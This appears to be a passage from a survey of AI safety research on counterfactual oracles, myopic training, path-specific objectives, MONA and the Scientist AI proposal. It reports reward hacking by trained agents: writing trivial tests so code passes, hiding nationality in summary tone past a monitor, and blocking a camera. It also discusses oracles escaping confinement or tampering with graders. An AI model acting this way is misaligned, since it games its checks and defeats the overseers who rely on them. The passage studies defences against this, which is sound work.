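4. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

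The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect F gets the best expected score by reporting its true expectation of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives such a rule:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

With g(o) = o², this is 2Fo − o². That equals the familiar −(F − o)² plus F², and the answer cannot affect F² when nobody reads the answer.

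The oracle's expected reward is the probability of erasure times its expected score given erasure. Nobody reads o in those cases, so o has no effect on F, and E[F | E, o] = E[F | E]. The best answer is therefore E[F | E], the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. For the bank, this is 0.10. The table compares this scoring with ordinary scoring. It uses squared error, so lower numbers are better.

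| Answer | Risk of a run once people read it | Expected error, ordinary scoring | Expected error, scored only if erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.122 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Announcing that a run is certain ties for the best answer under ordinary scoring but is the worst of the four answers under the erasure rule. The oracle also gains nothing by persuading readers to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero if anyone reads the answer.

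The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether its answer will be erased, because the 1% chance of erasure is its only incentive to be accurate. If it could tell that people would read its answer, every answer would score zero, and it would have no incentive to give an honest one.

In machine learning, developers would update the network only on erased episodes. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related scheme, in which the developers pick a random subset of cases to label after the system has made its decisions. Because any case might be a training case, the training cases resemble the ones people rely on. The drawback is that, at an erasure rate of 1%, the developers get one training example for every hundred questions, cannot read the answer to the erased question, and must wait for the outcome before they can train on it.

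Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made a profit between 0 and 25. If the public saw it, the company made 70% of that original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6, and was predicted to make 6, therefore made 7.8 when the prediction was published. The self-fulfilling forecast for that company was 10.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it. During training, the error on unread predictions fell to zero, while the error on published predictions did not. The experiment confirms that the reward works as calculated, but a network this small could hardly have manipulated anyone under any scoring rule.

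### What people can ask it

A counterfactual oracle can give long answers and several answers at once, because its reward can be the sum of the scores for many questions settled by the same erasure. It can also name the most likely outcome and give its probability. But an automated system must be able to score every answer after an erasure, without a person reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work gives a useful answer only if somebody would test the treatment after an erasure. The users must therefore commit to a plan for the unread case, and the answer's usefulness depends on that plan. They also can't discuss the answer with the oracle to clarify what it meant.

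In a 2019 forum post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles of this kind. His own example was choosing among a million safety projects. The funders commit that, if an erasure happens, they will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival.

One entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict a message from your future self. You promise that after an erasure you will watch events for a week, then write the most useful message you can to your past self. It might contain scientific results or the locations of disasters. The same entrant warned that if a hostile AI appears during that week, it might write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would then deliver its words to people in the present. If each message can pass on a later one, even a hostile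 AI that appears decades from now could get a message to the present.

Others in the discussion replied that the hostile AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain influence in a world where the erasure never happened, and it might not care to. The chain also breaks if people stop using oracles for as long as the erased question was meant to cover, perhaps with insurance to pay for the lost answers. A single step back is still possible, because the scoring rule removes only the oracle's own motive to manipulate, and the oracle will still predict a manipulative text if somebody else would have written one.

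In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people always read the answers, but the oracle may choose only from a short list that its designers consider safe. This limits what a message can do but does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. If depositors treat "run" as a forecast of 1 and "no run" as a forecast of 0, the oracle is right 95% of the time with either answer, so its choice largely determines what happens to the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against questions of this type. They also warn against splitting one long answer between two such oracles before scoring the first, since each could supply half of a dangerous message.

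### What the training record leaves open

Most forecasting systems learn from historical data, where no answer of theirs affected anything. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), asked what such a system would do once its answers did have effects. Their conclusion was that the data don't settle it. Suppose developers train a network on thousands of past banks for which nobody published a forecast. The network might have learned any of these rules:

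| Rule | Answer for a past bank | Answer the newspaper will print | Risk after printing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the world in which nobody reads the answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Predict the world as if the printed answer came from a fixed prior averaging 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Report a forecast that will hold once people read it | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Get the best expected score | 0.10 | 0 or 1 | 0.05 or 0.95 |

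All four rules fit the record equally well, so the developers can't tell from perfect accuracy in training which one the network learned. They find out which rule it learned when the paper prints an answer.

Rubi and Johannes want a consequence-blind oracle. They consider this equivalent to an oracle that follows LCDT, which here would assume that its printed answer has no effect on its readers. The row with the fixed prior describes one such oracle. It gives a single definite answer without searching for a fixed point, but somebody has to choose the prior.

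An oracle can be counterfactual without being consequence-blind. A person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman is describing a fictional world, but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe the world in which nobody reads its answer, but slant the description to influence real readers. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

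The erasure rule alone does not prevent this shading if the oracle optimizes for more than the current question. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle episodically myopic if it optimizes each prediction in isolation. An oracle that instead maximizes total accuracy over its lifetime would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes total error would do best if people stopped asking. Either could use its current answer to influence the questions it gets later.

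Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a bank forecast of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would lead people to ask easier questions afterwards. The false forecast adds 0.01 to the oracle's expected squared error if the answer is erased. If people read it, the easier questions would cut the expected error on each of the next twenty questions by 0.001, or 0.02 in total. The small chance of erasure scales down both the added error and the later reduction, so it doesn't discourage the lie, which has its effect in the 99% of cases where people read the answer.

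Two myopic oracles may still reason differently about their own choices. A causal oracle considers only what its own answer causes, while an acausal one may also reason superrationally, like the agent that refused to press Xu and Hubinger's button. It might accept a slightly worse score now because doing so suggests that earlier and later oracles are making the same sacrifice, which benefits it. Past records can't be used to detect this either, since a clever acausal oracle would give the same answers as a causal one whenever the answers affected nothing.

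A related gap concerns what the oracle does after answering. Rubi and Johannes distinguish an oracle whose goal is to give the most accurate forecast it can at the time from one whose goal is for the forecast to turn out right. The second oracle would help its forecast come true if it ever got the chance, but the historical data contain no such chances.

There are reasons to expect one of the better rules. An oracle has to estimate probabilities anyway, and reporting the estimate takes less computation than working out which report would score best, so training might favour plain reporting. A score-maximiser would choose a self-fulfilling forecast of 80% over one of 30%, because the outcome is then easier to predict, but a plain reporter would have no such preference. Rubi and Johannes also expected many self-fulfilling forecasts to look attractive to their readers, since people who learn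 that a plan will end badly tend to drop it. They made an exception for cases like selling shares before a predicted fall. A bank run is another such case, because each depositor is right to withdraw early if the others are going to.

One commenter thought oracles would obviously be myopic by default and wondered why the alternatives deserved so much discussion. The authors replied that they also thought myopia more likely than not, but that nothing in the training pushes towards it and nobody could test for it. Another commenter added that further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, could easily remove myopia.

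Training with real erasures does better than training on history here. If an oracle doesn't know whether an erasure is coming, answering 0.5 or 1 for the bank gives it a larger error on the erased episodes than answering 0.10, so training pushes it towards 0.10. The erased episodes also penalise an oracle that gives up accuracy for the sake of later questions. But this pressure lasts only as long as the developers keep erasing answers and the oracle can't predict when. How the developers select systems also matters. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways in which a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it on the effects of its predictions. For example, companies might compete over whose predictor has the best record, and self-fulfilling forecasts improve a record.

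### Answers that are wrong once read

A counterfactual oracle that works perfectly gives the newspaper a risk of 0.10, but the true risk after it answers is 0.14. Heitzig objects that the answer "describes the wrong world", because people who ask a question intend to read the reply. The error is harmless for eclipses, which forecasts don't affect. It is largest for questions where public reaction matters most, including many that a government would want to ask.

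The world after an erasure may also differ from a world without oracles. If the newspaper prints a forecast every month, a blank space might alarm depositors more than a low number would. The oracle would then correctly predict the effect of the blank space, and the newspaper would print that prediction in a month with no blank space.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a single number. It should be the smallest range that contains every risk that could result from a reader adopting some part of it. For the bank, this range runs from 0.10, the unread answer, to 0.50, the fixed point. A depositor who adopts any figure in the range produces a risk between 0.14 and 0.50, so the report remains correct however it is read. The rule leaves the oracle no choice of answer, which matters when there are several fixed points. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)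 warns that even a purely predictive system could then choose which self-fulfilling prediction to make. The Scientist AI design instead leaves that choice to a separate component with explicit, audited criteria.

The simple form of Heitzig's result assumes that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the numbers inside it would. Nervous depositors might well violate this assumption, since "somewhere between 10% and 50%" could alarm them more than either figure alone. A range is also less informative than a single number, and a depositor who focuses on its upper end still helps to bring about the worst case. The biggest drawback is that the system has to predict how people would react to many reports it never makes, and only its prediction for the report it does make can be checked against real outcomes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. Much of the counterfactual oracle's appeal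 is that it never needs such predictions.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes asking for forecasts that assume a particular reaction. The newspaper might ask for the risk of a run if the central bank guarantees deposits, and for the risk if it doesn't. Each forecast can't change the reaction it assumes, but it can affect which reaction the central bank chooses, so a single oracle might lie about one option to steer the bank towards the more predictable one. To prevent this, the paper proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. If each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus its rival's, a more predictable world helps both equally, so neither gains.

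### Several oracles at once

Erasing one oracle's answer does not hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own answer but predicts that people will see the other's.

Suppose two newspapers each publish an oracle's forecast for the same bank, and depositors respond to whichever forecast they can still read. If the first paper erases its answer, depositors read the second oracle's answer, b, and the risk is 0.05 + 0.9b. The same holds with the oracles swapped, so the only consistent answers are 0.5 and 0.5. If each paper independently erases 1% of its answers, both are occasionally blank at once, and the oracles settle at about 0.46. That is close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.5, even though each oracle ignores its own influence. The oracles would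 return to 0.10 if the papers shared one random device and always erased both answers together, but every rival forecaster with an audience would have to take part.

A single newspaper can cause the same trouble by asking twice. An editor whose answer is erased still wants a forecast and may ask a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If the first oracle expects the newspaper to print a second oracle's answer of 0.10, its own best answer is about 0.14. Rubi and Johannes doubted that users would resist asking again in different words, and even an honest answer to a related question can reveal the erased answer.

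A more drastic idea is to have the oracle predict a world in which it does not exist. Other oracles would still exist in that world. If there are two, each predicts the effect of the other's answer of 0.10 and answers 0.14. With three they answer 0.176, and with ten about 0.34, climbing towards 0.5 just as they do with retraining. If there is only one, people in the imagined world would still want an answer and have good reason to build another oracle. Rubi and Johannes concluded that the oracle would have to predict a world where oracles are impossible. Such a world might be too unlike ours to be useful, and nobody can create training examples from it. A commenter suggested a milder version, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. This removes the motive to build a second oracle but doesn't solve the training problem.

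### Influence outside the scored answer

The proof that the oracle gains nothing from influencing people covers only influence through its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle's box is perfect, so the answer is its only way to affect the world. They also assume that the oracle can't manipulate the automated grader.

Without these assumptions, the erasure rule gives the oracle a motive to interfere. An honest forecast for the bank still has an expected squared error of 0.09 in the erased episodes, because the oracle can't know whether the run will happen. If it found a way onto the internet and could start a run by spreading rumours, it could forecast 1, cause the run and have no error. It could also tamper with the record that the grader consults. Erasing the answer would prevent neither, and interfering would improve its score only in the erased episodes, because only those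 are scored.

A grader that only compares two stored numbers is harder to attack than a human reader, and ordinary training would not reinforce tampering that never happened during training. But a network optimizing to match the real outcome and one optimizing for a low recorded error behave identically until one of them finds a way to tamper. Even the first network might change the outcome to fit its forecast. To be safe without a perfect box, the oracle would have to treat the outcome as something it cannot influence by any route, but the erasure rule trains it to ignore only its influence through the answer.

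## Training that gives no credit for chosen effects

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so training never rewards it for the effects of those answers. Developers can apply the same idea to systems that act all the time, such as recommenders, by choosing which effects of an action count towards the score. Training should then give the system no reason to pursue the excluded effects. In practice, those effects can still influence training by a route the developers overlooked, and some of the earliest experiments looked for such routes.

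### Incentives that training hides

A recommender can predict clicks better by making its users more predictable, as in the example from Everitt, Carey and colleagues. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how systems change the data they will later receive. These changes can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so prevents the collision it predicted.

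Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call it revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The path test on causal influence diagrams finds incentives that are present. A recommender that learns only from its error on the current click may never learn to change its users, even though doing so would improve its score, in which case the incentive is present but hidden. They worried that developers were unknowingly relying on incentives staying hidden, and that a harmless-looking change to the training method could reveal them.

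They built two very small tests of whether a learner will make a worse prediction now to reduce its error later. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes all the error on the first number later. A learner that makes it for the later gain fails the test.

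In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The game has the same structure as the button in Xu and Hubinger's example, and its designers also want the short-sighted choice, which is to defect. The discount factor is the weight a learner gives to the next step's reward relative to the current one. The designers set it to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current reward and always defect.

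### Why a discount factor of zero is not always enough

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. This method trains many learners in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. The learners still had a discount factor of zero, but they often cooperated when the population was large and T was small.

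When T is more than 1, the effect occurs because the copying step scores each agent on the last reward of the interval, when an agent that has been cooperating benefits from its earlier cooperation. The effect also appeared with T = 1, when the copying step's time horizon is no longer than the agents'. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents, one of which switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the training method replaces one of them with a copy of it. At the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 and the new one earns 0.5. After that both earn −0.5, and if nothing else changes, copies of the cooperators replace them over the next few steps. Defecting gives an agent an advantage for only one step, so it cannot take over the population.

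A single learner can fail even without copying. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. They set the discount factor to zero and had the agent act at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, and this continued when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

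These agents fail because an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends to cooperate from a better starting position. Whenever defecting looks better, the agent switches to it, gets 0.5 once and then −0.5 at each further step until its average for defecting has fallen again. Its averages for cooperating and defecting both stay near −0.07. Xu and Hubinger's agent needed superrational reasoning to refuse the button, but Q-learning can reach the same result just by averaging. However, this happened only when the experimenters started the agent with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and without that memory it always learned to defect.

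Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. If an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever agent arrives next. As long as there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no agent returns to benefit from its own cooperation before the next round. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, none of the Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time.

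Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' tastes and the mix of users faster, and changed tastes more overall. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change only if they were more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems apparently could not exploit the incentive. In most runs, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

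Context swapping relies on the copies of the environment staying alike. On the simulated news site, each copy developed its own audience, so the best recommendations in one copy could be wrong in the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning in runs without population-based training. In runs that used population-based training, the users changed about as much as they did without swapping.

### Delicate state

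In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried another remedy on the same simulated news site. Their method separates out "delicate state", the parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate.

A designer who wanted to penalise bad changes to a user's political views, for example, would have to say which views are better, and it may be wrong to build such a ranking into a product. In other cases, the designer knows what they want but cannot enforce it, as when the system could alter the mechanism that computes its reward. The law can also be an obstacle, since it forbids a trading firm from rewarding its software for moving a market price. Finally, designers may want a division of labour in which the system does its task and leaves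 the wider effects to others, as a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences.

Removing the incentive to control a delicate variable is safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They hope political views are stable in this way, because people encounter many conflicting influences and can still think for themselves.

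### Computing a path-specific objective

An action can affect the agent's total reward through the delicate state and through everything else. A path-specific objective counts only the second part. Let U be the total reward, Z the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a harmless default action. The agent chooses the a that maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where Z(ā) means the delicate state as it would have developed after the default. Ordinary training instead maximises E[U(a, Z(a))]. To compute the objective, a designer does the following:

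1. Divide the state into delicate variables and the rest.
2. Choose a default way of acting.
3. Simulate how the delicate variables would develop under that default.
4. Simulate what the action under consideration does to everything else, using the delicate values from step 3.
5. Train the agent on the resulting reward.

In a made-up example, a user opens a news app twice, and the recommender shows one story each time. At first, the user clicks on local news with probability 0.6 and on outrage stories with probability 0.5. Seeing an outrage story raises the probability of clicking on another one to 0.9, while seeing local news changes nothing. A recommender trained on total clicks starts with outrage, because two outrage stories get an average of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks, while two local stories get 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

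A path-specific objective scores the second visit as though the user's tastes had not changed. Starting with outrage is then worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and starting with local news is worth 1.2, so the recommender starts with local news.

The simulated delicate state must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being considered, or the incentive comes back. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to produce such a state. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy that people trust. If that is too difficult, the designer can use a rule for how the variables usually change by themselves, or hold them at their current values. Holding them fixed works best when they would not have changed much.

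Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. For example, holding the reward function at its current setting gives an agent much like Holtman's agent with an input terminal. Context swapping is a weaker version of simulating a trusted policy. It only weakens the incentive because a learner eventually returns to the same copy, and the copies drift apart in the meantime.

Experiments alone cannot measure a path-specific effect over more than one step. An article might make a user visit more often, and the extra visits might add clicks both directly and by changing the user's tastes. To separate the two, the designer has to know how many clicks the extra visits would have added if the user's tastes had stayed the same, which cannot be observed in a real user. The method therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables are related.

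In a small demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person stands on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. With the person's position marked as delicate, the agent takes the long path. If it picks a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43. The agent can therefore still respond to a change in the person's position that it had no incentive to cause.

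### Not trying to influence users is different from not influencing them

For the news site, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty (how often they came back). They kept the learning algorithm and changed only the scores that determined which recommenders were copied in population-based training. The new scores measured how well each recommender would have done if its users' tastes had developed without its influence.

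In simulations with 100 random seeds, all three ways of setting the delicate state reduced the drift in users' tastes by similar amounts, with the simulated policy doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and the change in loyalty stayed about the same, as intended. The extra computation added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

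Removing the incentive to change users' tastes could not stop them from drifting, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Tastes drifted under every method, even when the site recommended articles completely at random. An accurate recommender caused faster drift, with or without the incentive, because it showed users the same topics more often.

Suppose the user of the invented news app clicks on outrage stories with probability 0.7 from the start. With tastes held fixed, starting with outrage is worth 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 and starting with local news is worth 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The recommender now starts with outrage because the user already likes it. As a side effect, the user's appetite for outrage grows just as much as it would if the recommender had aimed for that.

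An impact measure that penalised any change in users would give the recommender an incentive to keep their tastes as they were, perhaps by hiding a good argument that might change their minds. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive to influence users, since people should be free to change their views in response to evidence. A path-specific objective leaves them free to do so, but it doesn't protect a person if the content that interests them most would also radicalise them.

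### How the state is divided into variables

The method protects only the variables that the designer marks as delicate. Krueger and colleagues count driving away unpredictable users as an unwanted way to improve accuracy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt allow the recommender to influence loyalty, because they consider it fine for a site to win loyal users by serving them well. Their recommender can therefore still gain from an audience of predictable people, even though it has no incentive to change any one person's tastes. The two papers use nearly the same simulation but differ on which variables a recommender may influence, which is partly an ethical question.

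The designer of a recommender for a real website has no ready-made list of variables. If the designer marks political views as delicate but forgets trust in newspapers, the recommender is still free to gain clicks by lowering that trust. The method also needs at least a partial record of tastes and beliefs to simulate how they develop, and these are hard to observe. LCDT has a similar weakness because someone has to mark which parts of the world are agents. Path-specific objectives can protect things that are not agents, such as the computer that stores the reward, but only if the designer thinks of them.

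### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a method that doesn't require this list. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), withholds credit for everything that happens after the current step.

The method targets reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are necessary. An early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one, and human overseers may not understand the plan even if they see every step.

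In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's choice of action a_i in situation s_i maximises the current reward plus the later rewards it expects:

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …]

where γ is the discount factor. MONA instead maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

Each action is scored by its immediate reward plus approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from how things turn out. This is simple to implement. Developers record whole episodes, split them into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if it were a complete episode.

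Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation, its immediate reward and its approval, but nothing later. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent also has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. In the fault-report example, MONA would remove the 10 points for being allowed to continue, because the human grants these at a later step. But if the overseer gives more approval to reports that mention no fault, the agent still has an incentive to hide the fault. Unlike an LCDT agent, which has no preference about a human's approval, a MONA agent seeks approval and may try to deceive whoever gives it.

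### Tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both agents the same rewards. Two of these had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024.

In the first environment, Gemini wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward depended on how many of the tests the code passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the experimenters told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

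After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later the agent settled on code that returned a constant. The MONA agent got no credit at the test-writing step for passing its tests later, so training did not favor easy tests. It wrote more varied tests and sorted the list correctly. Across ten random seeds, it earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that the experimenters had held back.

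The second environment was a loan office. The agent summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to approve the loan using only its summary. The experimenters biased the data so that comparing income with expenses gave the answer scored as right 70% of the time, while nationality gave it every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

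The MONA agent scored close to this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it, although a monitor checking the summaries for references to nationality found almost nothing. The ordinary agent had learned to write gloomier summaries for English applicants, for whom the correct decision in the data was rejection, and then to base its decisions on the tone. When the experimenters swapped only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

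The monitor does not seem to have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and that the reluctance shaped which strategies it tried.

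The third environment was a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could push in both if it first blocked the camera with a box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used data released by the MONA team to calculate how often neural-network agents used this hack. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used it 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained with MONA behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never used the hack.

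A short-sighted agent might avoid the hack only because it never tries it. To rule this out, the MONA team also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the right behaviour. MONA therefore removes the reward for the hack and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering it.

### Where the approval comes from

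The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why in the loan office experiment. They had an untrained copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, so the hack returned even though the training was still short-sighted.

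The MONA team describes several ways to set the approval. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer judges whether the action looks useful assuming the agent will carry on, which is easier because people can often evaluate plans they could not have made. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer might also base approval on a prediction market. But traders who notice hidden clues in a summary might predict a high score, and the summary would then earn approval without the overseer ever learning why. If the overseer waits for the outcome and bases the approval on that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

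In the grid experiment, the experimenters calculated near-perfect approval from a policy that already behaved well, but real overseers would have nothing like this. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to plan several steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some planning horizon still gave good performance without hacking.

In a follow-up preprint, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best of these agents never hacked but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

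This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. The runs were also much shorter than the original, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million, and Heath ran most versions only once. With more training, the agents might have become competent or started to hack. But the result does show that the 99.9% figure depends on a quality of approval that nobody yet knows how to provide for harder tasks.

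### The performance cost

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward an optimal agent would get. If the approval equals the future reward a human expert would get, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as a perfect imitation of the expert. It can do better because it picks the best action at each step, even if the expert would have chosen another.

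MONA's drawback is that it also excludes good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match that included Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Surprising moves are safe to reward in Go because the game has a perfect measure of success. When the measure is flawed, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant or a hack, and MONA excludes both. The team did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still find and correct. They developed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

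Developers can recover some performance by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead, but this risks longer hacks. Planning further ahead also doesn't always increase reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For similar reasons, they cannot prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. An agent may begin a long hack without planning to, because the first steps look good in the short term, though they consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for hacks.

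MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge reliably, which might be very small for a very capable system.

Another risk, suggested by the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, is that selecting among agents could bring back long-term behaviour. MONA's update rule is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, which did not prevent such behaviour in their experiments once population-based training started copying the best agents. If developers train many MONA agents and keep those with the best results over whole episodes, they are again selecting for the later effects that the update rule ignores. MONA's tests compared separate training runs, with no copying between agents, so they do not show how well it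 would work under such selection.

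## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without feedback from its effects

MONA still trains an agent, and that agent may deceive the overseer whose approval it seeks. The Scientist AI proposal would instead train a system that only estimates probabilities, and would keep the effects of those estimates out of its training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues first described it in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In June of that year, Bengio founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (latest version dated 14 July 2026), also by Bengio and colleagues, describes the design in the most detail.

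The central component, called the Predictor, is allowed to forecast the effects of its own outputs. It could correctly predict how the human would react to either report in the example of the assistant with the fault, and how depositors would react to any forecast it might give about the bank. It therefore doesn't need the false causal model of an LCDT agent, or the ignorance of itself that Byrnes wanted for his oracle. However, none of its training signals depend on those effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then, playing for Brazil, loses on purpose. The player has a reason to do this only if he gains from being right regardless of how the forecast came true. Training is supposed never to reward the Predictor in this way.

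### From raw text to a released answer

Language models first learn by continuing text that people wrote, often in pursuit of some goal. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model imitating this text also picks up those goals, including self-preservation, and that later training on human approval rewards it for its effects on people. They call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified.

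The first safeguard is to rewrite the training data, a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the claim appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. That record is true whether or not the claim is. The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer because nobody observes it directly. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine the internet filling up with pages that say the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would start to repeat the claim, but the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

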